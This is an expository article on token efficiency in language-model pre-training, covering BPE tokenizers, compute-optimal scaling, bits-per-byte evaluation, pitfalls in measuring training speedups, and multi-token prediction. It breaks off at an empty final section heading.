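# Token efficiency in language-model pre-training: multi-token prediction, superword tokenizers and what their speedups are worth

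## Tokens, bytes and the cost of a training step

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, the network predicts the next token at every point in a very large collection of text. Processing a token takes roughly the same computation whether it holds one letter or a long word. The computation needed to train a good model therefore depends on how many tokens the text is split into and how much the model learns from each, and token efficiency covers both.

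According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), current language models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and are trained on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens.

### From text to tokens

Computers store text as bytes. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, an English letter or a space takes up one byte and most Chinese characters take three. Some networks read bytes one at a time, but this produces long sequences, which take more compute to process. Most models instead use a tokenizer, a separate program that cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and gives the network each token's number in that list. Developers build the vocabulary before training starts and normally don't change it afterwards.

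The compression rate of a tokenizer, written T, is the average number of bytes per token. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way," a 40-byte sentence that an ordinary tokenizer splits into 13 tokens, or 3.1 bytes per token. This rate is fairly low because the words are short. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4.57 bytes per token on a large body of plain English for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 entries. The rate depends on the text as well as the tokenizer. English words mostly become one token each, but in an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

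### Byte-pair encoding

Developers usually build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, which had struggled with words outside their fixed word lists. BPE counts neighbouring pairs of symbols in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. The procedure is deterministic and uses no neural network.

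Sennrich and colleagues' toy program starts from a sample with four different words: "low" (five times), "lower" (twice), "newest" (six times) and "widest" (three times). At first each letter is its own symbol, and a special mark ends each word. The pair e + s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". No other pair occurs more often, so "es" becomes a symbol. The pair es + t also occurs nine times and becomes "est", and a third merge joins "est" to the end-of-word mark. Then l + o, which occurs seven times, becomes "lo", and lo + w becomes "low". After these five merges, the tokenizer can encode "lowest", which is not in the sample, as two tokens, "low" and "est".

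Current versions of BPE mostly start from the 256 bytes instead of letters, so that they can encode any text. A rule from 2015 that merges do not cross word boundaries has largely survived. Sennrich and colleagues adopted it for efficiency, since the program can then work from a list of distinct words and their counts instead of the running text. As a side effect, an ordinary BPE token never covers more than one word, however large the vocabulary. A token such as "by the way" needs a tokenizer that relaxes the rule.

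### Prediction, loss and the gradient step

The network first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand), in a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, called the trunk, which at each position in the sequence combines information from that token and the ones before it. The trunk produces another list of numbers at each position, and the output layer turns this list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one.

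Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified example with four possible tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The correct token is the one that comes next in the training text, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.5. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

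A training step changes the parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient measures how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. For each of the four scores, the gradient is the token's probability, minus one if it is the right token. If "all" is the right token, the gradients are −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Moving against the gradient raises the score of "all" and lowers the other three in those proportions. Backpropagation continues the calculation back through the output layer, the trunk and the embedding table to find the gradient for every parameter in them.

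In next-token prediction, the standard training task, each position supplies one correct token and so one correction of this kind. A step averages the corrections from many positions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million predictions per step.

### The cost rule, in tokens and in bytes

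Researchers count training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple estimate. During the forward pass, which produces the predictions, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, needs about twice as many, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens of training data:

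C ≈ 6ND

The estimate omits part of the compute for attention, the operation through which one position draws on earlier ones. This part grows with the length of the context, but it is small unless the context is very long for the width of the network. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded embeddings from N, which matters more when the vocabulary is large. Looking up a row in the embedding table takes almost no compute, but the output layer has to score every entry at every position. Liu and colleagues started from a design with 7.30 billion parameters, and their vocabulary of 200,000 tokens brought it to 8.12 billion. They trained their baseline on about 330 billion tokens, for which 6ND gives 1.61 × 10²² FLOPs, while their own count was 1.72 × 10²². An error of six or seven per cent hardly matters in planning a training run, but it matters in judging a claimed saving of about that size.

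Two tokenizers will turn the same text into different numbers of tokens, so D is a poor measure of how much text a model has read. If the text has B bytes and the tokenizer averages T bytes per token, then D = B/T, and the rule becomes, as Limisiewicz and colleagues write it:

C ≈ 6NB/T

For a given model and text, training compute is inversely proportional to T. Raising T from 4.5 to 6 bytes per token removes a quarter of the tokens and about a quarter of the compute. Only experiments can show how well the model learns from the longer tokens.

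### Compute-optimal training

A fixed budget C can pay for a large model and few tokens or for a small model and many. Training is compute-optimal when the split gives the lowest loss the budget allows. To find that split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods fits the final loss with the formula

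L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training. Each term shrinks as its variable grows, but with 6ND fixed at C, increasing one variable means decreasing the other. The best split is the one that minimizes the loss.

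The three methods estimate that the best model size grows as C to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.73 for parameters, which favours much larger models trained on relatively little text. The learning-rate schedule shrinks the steps as training goes on, and Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to earlier runs that did not match this schedule to the length of training. The two teams also counted parameters and compute differently. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves embeddings out of both, while the 2022 work includes them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains.

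Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 1 trillion on 21.2 trillion. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these projections. Substituting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so with ten times the compute, the model and the number of tokens should each be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this by comparing Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with Gopher, an earlier model that used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

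The figure of 20 dates from 2022 and is not fixed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work that also found roughly equal growth of parameters and tokens, including one study in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that bytes, rather than tokens, should grow in step with parameters. Many developers also deliberately train on far more tokens than the optimum. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) cites models, including Llama 3, that were trained on ten times as many tokens as the rule recommends. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers do this because a large model is expensive every time someone uses it, so training a smaller one for longer can be worthwhile.

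### Bits per byte

Loss per token is a misleading measure when tokenizers differ. A longer token carries more text and is harder to guess, so its loss will usually be higher even if the model predicts the text just as well. The way round this is to add up the losses over the whole text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the sum of their losses is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Dividing by the number of bytes puts models with different tokenizers on one scale, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats into bits:

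bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing the average loss per token by (ln 2 × T) gives the same result. A stored byte takes eight bits, so a model that reaches 0.8 bits per byte could in principle compress the text to a tenth of its size. Liu et al. and Limisiewicz et al. both use bits per byte, though it does not always rank models in the same order as practical tests do.

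The two measures can disagree. Suppose two models with 8 billion parameters are trained on the same trillion bytes of text, one with tokenizer A and the other with tokenizer B.

| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token (T) | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 2.40 | 3.15 |
| Bits per byte | 0.769 | 0.757 |
| Tokens in 1 trillion bytes | 222 billion | 167 billion |
| Training cost, in FLOPs | 1.07 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²¹ |

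The model with tokenizer B looks much worse than A per token, but it is slightly better per byte and takes a quarter less compute to train. Although the text is identical, A is trained on about 28 tokens per parameter and B on about 21. A developer could also train B with as much compute as A, which would cover 1.33 trillion bytes. That would be a different comparison and would probably show a wider gap.

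### Three ways to get more from a step

Multi-token prediction adds output modules to a shared trunk so that each position is trained to predict several tokens, for example the next four, instead of only the next one. The number of positions, B/T, doesn't change, and the extra modules add compute, so any saving must come from reaching a given quality after fewer positions.

Superword tokenizers permanently put more text into each token. This raises T and reduces the compute needed per byte, both in training and when the model later generates text. Each position still has a single target, but it is harder to predict, and the finished model depends on the new vocabulary.

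For part of training, token superposition averages the embeddings of neighbouring tokens, so the trunk processes fewer positions for the same text. Training later goes back to one token per position. The finished model keeps its ordinary tokenizer and needs the usual amount of compute to generate text.

A developer could also combine multi-token prediction with superword tokens. Liu and colleagues think their benefits may be independent.

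## How a claimed training speedup is measured

A claim that a method trains models "twice as fast" means little unless readers know what was held equal in the comparison. In the earlier example, the model with tokenizer B used less compute than the model with tokenizer A when both trained on the same text. Given the same compute, it would train on more text. A paper could present either comparison as fair, and a new tokenizer might do better than the old one in one comparison but worse in the other.

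### What to hold equal

| Held equal | Methods that benefit | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | Superword tokenizers, which cover more text with the same tokens; multi-token prediction, because this count ignores its extra modules | The amount of text and the compute per token |
| Bytes of text | Short tokens and extra output modules, which put more compute into each byte | The compute that longer tokens save |
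| Training FLOPs | Superword tokenizers and token superposition, which spend less on each byte and so read more text | Whether that much text exists, and how well the hardware runs |
| Hardware hours | Methods built from large, regular operations that existing software runs well | Other chips and better code, which could change the result |
| Total parameters | Small vocabularies, which leave more of the total for the trunk | The low cost of looking up an embedding |
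| Context length in bytes | Short tokens, because a superword model loses its wider view of the text | The extra attention compute for longer sequences |
| Inference cost | Superword tokenizers, which can afford a larger model at the same cost per byte; multi-token prediction, if its extra modules draft text | Training cost, which is all that token superposition reduces |

The choice between an equal-data and an equal-compute comparison depends on whether data or compute is scarcer. A developer who has more good text than compute to train on it should use the equal-compute result, while one who is running out of text, for example in a language with little written material online, should use the equal-data result.

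If two models have the same context length in tokens, the one with longer tokens can draw on more of the preceding text. A context of 4,096 tokens holds about 18,400 bytes at 4.5 bytes per token and 24,600 at 6. Shortening the context of the 6-byte model to 3,072 tokens removes the advantage.

No experiment can change the tokenizer and hold everything else equal. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) reanalysed 102 of the models that Meister (2026) had trained with dozens of different tokenizers and released in *TokEval*. These 102 models had the same layers and saw the same documents in the same order. But their vocabularies ranged from 64,000 to 200,000 entries, so their parameter counts ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion. The same documents came to between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens, so the number of training steps also varied, as did the compute per byte.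 TokSuite, another released collection, gives each model the same number of tokens and therefore different amounts of text, while Liu and colleagues matched compute in their SuperBPE experiments. Because the three hold different quantities fixed, their results could disagree without any of them being wrong.

### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the compute the baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute the new method needs. A multiplier of 1.25 means the new method needs 80% of the baseline's compute. To estimate the multiplier, researchers train the baseline at several compute budgets, fit a curve to the final losses, and read off the compute at which the curve reaches the new method's loss.

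In this hypothetical example, the baseline's final loss is 2 + C^(−0.15) nats per token, where C is training compute in arbitrary units. A new method with the same tokenizer reaches a final loss 0.02 nats per token lower at every compute budget. Each row below is a separate, finished training run.

| Compute used | Baseline loss | New method's loss | Baseline compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
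|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.980 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 2.708 | 2.688 | 12.1 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 2.501 | 2.481 | 131 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.355 | 2.335 | 1,470 | 1.47 |

In the last row, the gap is less than 1% of the loss, but the baseline would need almost 50% more compute to close it because the loss curve is nearly flat there. The figure of 1,470 is also an extrapolation, since it lies beyond the largest baseline run.

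A shrinking loss gap does not by itself show that a method helps less at larger scale. If the multiplier were a constant 1.3, the gap would still shrink from 0.039 nats in the top row to 0.014 in the bottom row.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for converting a small change in loss into a change in compute. If loss falls as C to the power −α, where C is compute, the percentage change in compute is 1/α times the percentage change in loss. The paper cites estimates of α as low as 0.05 for language models, so a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in compute. The rule is less accurate for larger changes, and under the exact power law the baseline would need 50% more compute to lower its loss by 2%. Any error in the measured loss is also multiplied by about twenty when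 it is converted to compute.

Some published speedups closely resemble the compute multiplier. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. For each model size, Wen and colleagues fitted the baseline's loss as a function of training tokens, then divided the tokens the baseline would need to reach the same loss by the tokens the new optimizer had used. This ratio equals the compute multiplier only if a step takes the same time with both optimizers. They estimated that the more elaborate optimizers add under 10% to the time per step with good code, and left this out of the ratio. That is reasonable for a speedup of 1.4, but a 10% slower step would cancel a speedup of 1.1.

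Fixing the model size also slightly overstates the new method's speedup. A developer could lower the baseline's loss by enlarging the model as well as training it for longer, and the best mix of the two never takes more compute than longer training alone.

### The dispute over bits per byte

When the tokenizer stays the same, as in multi-token prediction and token superposition, bits per byte is the loss per token multiplied by a constant. The objections that follow matter only for superword tokenizers and other changes to the vocabulary.

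One objection is that the usual calculation overstates the length of the code. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" has four segmentations: cab, ca + b, c + ab and c + a + b. The model gives some probability to each, and the true probability of the string is their sum. The usual score counts only the segmentation that the tokenizer produces, so it gives an upper bound on the number of bits. A long text has too many segmentations to add up, but researchers can estimate the sum from a sample.

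Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued for using the sum. They trained English and German models on news and estimated the sum from 128 sampled segmentations of each test document. Using the sum made a negligible difference on news, but on abstracts of scientific papers it lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by up to 1.9%, or only about 0.4% in bits. Chirkova and colleagues tested two released models, GPT-2 and the multilingual BLOOM, and mostly found gaps under 0.5%. With GPT-2, the gap was 0.3% on English news, 1.6% on tweets and 2.0% on transcribed speeches. With BLOOM, it was 0.1% on French and 1.3% on Basque. Long, rare words seem to cause much of the gap.

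Overstating the loss distorts the comparison only if the overstatement differs between the two tokenizers. At Qiu and colleagues' exponent, a difference of half a per cent in the loss could correspond to about 10% of the compute. Both studies used ordinary tokenizers. A superword vocabulary allows more segmentations of the same text, because "by the way" can be one token or three, so the overstatement could be larger.

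The bigger argument is over whether bits per byte is neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight sources that call it neutral or fair, including the papers by Liu and colleagues and Limisiewicz and colleagues. To test this, they consider models that have learned nothing. Such a model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, so every token costs log₂ V bits. With T bytes per token, the score is

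bits per byte = log₂ V / T

A larger vocabulary raises both log₂ V and T, and the two effects do not generally cancel. On English web text with ordinary BPE, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest score, 3.24, at a vocabulary of about 24,000, compared with 3.93 at about a million. The best size was about 8,300 for program code, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, the score kept falling through the largest vocabulary tested.

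The type of tokenizer also affects the loss before training. With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, giving each entry equal probability produces a loss of 17.6 bits per token, which is 3.91 bits per byte if tokens average 4.5 bytes and 2.93 if they average 6. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared the ordinary and superword tokenizers that Liu and colleagues released at this size, and measured an untrained loss 0.88 bits per byte lower with the superword tokenizer.

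This happens because building a vocabulary is already a form of learning. BPE turns common strings into single tokens, so even uniform guessing over those tokens gives ordinary text more probability than gibberish. If a tokenizer instead cut text into fixed-length blocks and had an entry for every possible block, an untrained model would score exactly 8 bits per byte, whatever the block length.

A head start may not last through training, so subtracting 0.88 from a trained superword model's result would be a mistake. One of Meister's tokenizers, a variant of BPE that balances languages, needs about 14% fewer tokens than ordinary BPE for the same text in 31 languages, with the same vocabulary size, so an untrained model would start well ahead with it. After training, however, the model scored 1.186 bits per byte on those languages, worse than the 1.159 with ordinary BPE.

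Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no other metric can remove the problem, because no metric can have three desirable properties at once: the true distribution of text scores best, models with identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Suppose the text follows the distribution of untrained model A. Then A must beat every model with different predictions, including one that uses A's tokenizer but copies the predictions of untrained model B. The copy must score the same as B because their predictions are identical, so A also beats B, and the two untrained models do not tie.

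The only drawback of bits per byte is that untrained models with different tokenizers can get different scores. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would fix this, but two models that predict every text equally well could then get different scores, which seems worse for judging a finished model. Schaeffer and Koyejo themselves accept bits per byte as a measure of how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text.

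Another metric, the unigram-normalized loss, compares the probability a model gives each token with how often that token occurs. An earlier study defended it on the grounds that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came from pooling small and large models, and that it fell to 0.057 once they removed the effect of size. On the same runs, the unigram-normalized loss was lowest at vocabularies between about 10,000 and 48,000, while bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, about 96,000.

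Lower bits per byte was at most weakly associated with higher task scores in Meister's models, which cover 85 tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo correlated the score on each benchmark with bits per byte on that benchmark's own text. If models with lower bits per byte reliably scored higher, the correlations would be strongly negative. They were +0.02 on BLiMP, a grammar test, −0.22 and −0.28 on the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval, and −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Noise between training runs weakens these correlations but cannot explain why they are so small, since it would still allow magnitudes of 0.5 to 0.9.

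Code length and accuracy can differ partly because code length includes bits that don't affect accuracy. In a multiple-choice question, some bits encode the fact that the answer is one of those listed, and some encode which one it is. Accuracy depends only on which listed answer the model chooses. Across 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the number of bits needed to encode that the answer was one of those listed.

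Tomasz Limisiewicz replied in October 2026 that researchers should measure bits per byte on held-out text from the training mixture, where it is a good but imperfect early signal. On Meister's models, bits per byte measured this way has a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K, but only −0.26 with HumanEval, −0.16 with MBPP and +0.11 with BLiMP. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that the sign of the correlation depends on the text, because on multilingual text the tokenizers with more bits per byte had better MBPP scores. A developer choosing a tokenizer needs a measure that predicts benchmark scores, whatever it strictly measures, so the GSM8K correlation gives Limisiewicz some support. The other three correlations are a good reason not to rely on bits per byte alone.

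### Weak baselines

Research on optimizers shows how much of a claimed speedup can come from the baseline. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and many papers report alternatives that are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues tested ten of these alternatives against AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the compute-optimal number of tokens.

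Each optimizer has hyperparameters, settings the developer chooses before training. They include the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Wen and colleagues varied one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. They did this separately for every optimizer because the best values differ. Weight decay worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer, so using the same value for both puts one of them at a disadvantage.

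Many earlier papers took their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3. Raising only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. No alternative optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives, including the popular Muon, were only about 1.1 times as fast, and their average task scores were no better than AdamW's.

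A baseline can be weak even after tuning. The paper that introduced the optimizer Sophia searched for the best learning rate for AdamW, the baseline, but used software that did not fully shuffle the training data. This made the best rate for AdamW much lower. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models under half a billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues dispute that the speedup declines as models grow. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay with model size. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings were scaled incorrectly, the advantage quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller runs, and they describe fully checking this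 prediction only for AdamW. Poor settings for the new optimizers could therefore explain some of the decline, though the two studies also differ in other ways. In both studies, tuning changed the apparent speedup about as much as the choice of optimizer did.

Comparisons of token-efficiency methods carry the same risk. Longer tokens or extra prediction targets change the gradients, so the best learning rate may change too. Reusing the baseline's settings can make the new method look worse than it is, and tuning only the new method can make it look better than it is.

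### Schedules, seeds and scale

Training usually ends with a period in which the learning rate falls towards zero and the loss drops quickly. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times during this period, so the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through training may have the higher loss at the end. They advise comparing only finished runs. Comparing a finished short run with a checkpoint from the middle of a longer baseline run is particularly misleading, because the baseline has not yet had its final drop in loss. The effect of the learning-rate decay is then mistaken for a benefit of the new method.

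Random seeds set the initial parameters and sometimes the order of the data. Meister retrained five configurations three or four times with different seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.00109 bits per byte, on scores of around 0.72. This is about 0.15% of the loss. If α is 0.05, that corresponds to roughly 3% of the compute, or 4% for the difference between two single runs, so a claimed saving of 5% based on one run per method could easily be luck. Among the 20 lowest distinct scores in Meister's main results, 19 of the 22 gaps between neighbouring tokenizers were smaller than one standard deviation. Task scores can be much noisier. On MBPP, the standard deviation between seeds was 6.4 percentage points, in a table where the custom tokenizers scored from 0 to 25%.

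Rankings can also differ between small and large models. Meister ranked 18 tokenizers by bits per byte at four model sizes and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. τ was 0.88 between the models with 222 and 381 million parameters and 0.92 between 381 and 596 million, but it fell to 0.75 between 596 million and 1.27 billion, which means about one pair in eight changed order.

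Some of these reversals are larger than the variation between random seeds. At 596 million parameters, a SuperBPE tokenizer scored 0.8127 and an ordinary BPE tokenizer with a similar rule for splitting text at punctuation scored 0.8179 (lower is better). At 1.27 billion parameters, the SuperBPE tokenizer was behind, with 0.7259 against 0.7185. Meister recommends small runs for discarding clearly bad tokenizers and full-size runs for choosing among the good ones. Rankings also may not carry over to other training data. For 25 tokenizers tested on program code, the ranking after training mostly on natural language had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking after training on mathematics and code, and the confidence interval included zero.

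### A checklist for speedup claims

- What did the researchers hold equal, and does the method still win at equal compute?
- Does the compute count include extra modules, a larger output layer and slower steps?
- If the claim is a multiplier, did any baseline run actually reach the target loss, or does the figure depend on an extrapolated curve?
- Did the researchers tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method, and separately from it?
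- Had both runs finished their learning-rate schedules?
- How many seeds did they use, and is the gap clearly larger than the spread between them?
- If the tokenizers differ, do they report bits per byte on several kinds of text, as well as task scores?
- At how many model sizes did they test the method, and does the multiplier hold up as the models grow?

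## How multi-token prediction works

Multi-token prediction trains extra output modules to predict tokens beyond the next one. It dates back to a 2018 method for faster text generation. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to pre-training models with up to 13 billion parameters, and most later versions build on its version.

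### The parallel design

In the text "So long and thanks for all the fish", with one token per word, an ordinary model's only target at "thanks" is "for". A model that predicts four tokens at each position has "for", "all", "the" and "fish" as its targets there.

The trunk processes the sequence once and produces a list of d numbers, the hidden state, at each position. Four output modules, usually called heads, start from these hidden states. Each head has one transformer layer of its own, the same kind of layer that makes up the trunk. The heads share one output matrix, which turns the d numbers from a head into a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The prediction of head i at position t is

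P(token t+i | tokens 1 to t) = softmax(U · Hᵢ(z))

where z stands for the trunk's hidden states up to position t, Hᵢ for the head's own layer and U for the output matrix.

The training loss is the sum of the heads' cross-entropy losses over all positions, with equal weights. If the four heads at "thanks" give the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, their losses are 0.69, 0.92, 1.20 and 2.30 nats, or 5.12 in total. Tokens further ahead are harder to predict, so the heads that predict them contribute most of the loss. The trunk receives gradients from all four heads.

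A simple implementation would run all the heads forward and then all of them backward. It would have to hold n sets of V scores in memory for each position, plus their gradients, and V is usually much larger than d. With four heads, a vocabulary of 32,000 and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that means 128,000 scores per position. Gloeckle and colleagues changed the order of the work:

1. Run the trunk forward and keep its hidden states.
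2. Run one head forward to get its scores and loss, then backward to get its gradient at the hidden states.
3. Add this gradient to a running total, delete the scores and go on to the next head.
4. After the last head, run the trunk backward once, starting from the total.

The result is the same because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Only one head's scores are in memory at any time, so peak memory falls from O(nV + d) to O(V + d).

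Gloeckle and colleagues kept the total number of parameters equal by removing one trunk layer for every extra head. In the four-token version of their 32-layer model with 6.7 billion parameters, this leaves 29 layers between the input and the next-token prediction. That version took 7% longer to train than the ordinary model. The overhead was 9% at 13 billion parameters and 22% at 0.3 billion. They attribute it to the way their software spreads the work over many processors, and expect better code to remove it. Better code could not remove all of the overhead, because the model now uses the output matrix four times per position instead of once. By the 6N rule, the three additional uses add about 2.4 billion FLOPs per token at 6.7 billion parameters, or about 6% of the total.

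### Sequential modules

Parallel heads do not receive each other's predictions, so each one has to spread its probability over every way the text might go. *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of naming a poker hand in two words. The hand might be "full house" or "high card", so the first word could be "full" or "high" and the second "house" or "card". Choosing the words independently can produce "full card", which is not a hand. A single head that scored every combination would be far too large, since a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens.

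DeepSeek (2024) used a sequential design for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Each extra module receives the output of the previous stage and the embedding of the next token in the training text. A linear projection combines these two lists of numbers into one, and a transformer layer processes the result. The modules share the main model's embedding table and output matrix. In the example, the modules at "thanks" would work as follows.

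| | Target | Input in the parallel design | Input in the sequential design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | for | trunk state | trunk state |
| First extra module | all | trunk state | trunk state and "for" |
| Second extra module | the | trunk state | first module's output and "all" |
| Third extra module | fish | trunk state | second module's output and "the" |

Because every module receives the intervening tokens, its prediction depends on them, as it does in ordinary next-token prediction.

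DeepSeek-V3 has only the first of these extra modules. DeepSeek multiplied the module's loss by 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and by 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion, so next-token prediction always had most of the weight. In Gloeckle and colleagues' design, the next-token loss is one of four equally weighted terms. DeepSeek also added its module without removing a layer from the trunk. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the chain of modules slows training and that DeepSeek's comparison with and without the module does not account for this.

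The sequential design is now the usual one. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that use it, and Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, adds Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3. A possible weakness is that a module that receives the intervening tokens may rely on them and make little use of the trunk's state, in which case training would do less to make the trunk encode information about later tokens. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) describes this risk and proposes passing those tokens only through a small component outside the trunk.

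### More targets, the same text

In both designs, the extra targets come from text that the model would have trained on anyway, but the extra modules increase the compute needed per token. Teoh measured this increase for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and three small sequential modules. The modules raised training compute from 8.16 billion to 10.28 billion FLOPs per token, or by 26%. On one processor, speed fell from about 62,900 to 49,800 tokens per second. The modules' own layers are small, and about two-thirds of the extra compute comes from using the output matrix three more times. With the same total FLOPs, the model could train on only 79% as much text. Multi-token prediction therefore saves compute only if the model learns more from the extra targets than it would have from the missing text. The percentage increase in compute is smaller for larger models and for those with a single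 extra module, such as DeepSeek-V3.

### What happens to the extra modules

After training, developers can discard the extra modules and generate text with the main output alone. The finished model then works like any other language model.

The extra heads can instead be kept for self-speculative decoding. Ordinary generation needs a full pass through the model for every token, but checking several proposed tokens takes only one pass because the model can process them in parallel. For example, if the text so far is "So long and", the main output might choose "thanks" while three parallel heads draft "for", "all" and "your" in the same pass. The next pass processes "thanks for all your" and gives the main output's own choice after each word. It chooses "for" after "thanks" and "all" after "for", so the model keeps both drafts. After "all" it chooses "the", which replaces "your". This second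 pass has produced three tokens, along with new drafts for the next pass to check.

Drafting does not change the text if the program always takes the main output's most probable token and accepts only drafts that match it. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* that accepting near misses is faster but can change the text. Exact checking also solves the poker problem, since "card" would not match the main output's most probable token after "full".

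With all four heads, Gloeckle and colleagues got an average of 3.50 tokens per pass on program code, which made generation 3.05 times as fast, and 3.12 on Wikipedia text, which made it 2.74 times as fast. Returns diminish as a model predicts further ahead. One that predicted 32 bytes at a time produced about 15 bytes per pass and ran 10.8 times as fast. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3's main output accepted 85 to 90% of the drafts from its single module, which made generation 1.8 times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's later paper on hardware, reports 80 to 90% acceptance in real-world use and the same speedup, with a slight loss of total throughput.

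Faster generation is reason enough to train the modules even if they don't improve the trunk, so their popularity is weak evidence that they make training more efficient. Developers can also speed up generation without using multi-token prediction in pre-training. According to Teoh, DeepSeek recently dropped it from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in favour of DSpark, a drafting module trained after pre-training. It is not yet clear how well such modules work with a trunk that was trained to predict only the next token.

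### Why more targets might help

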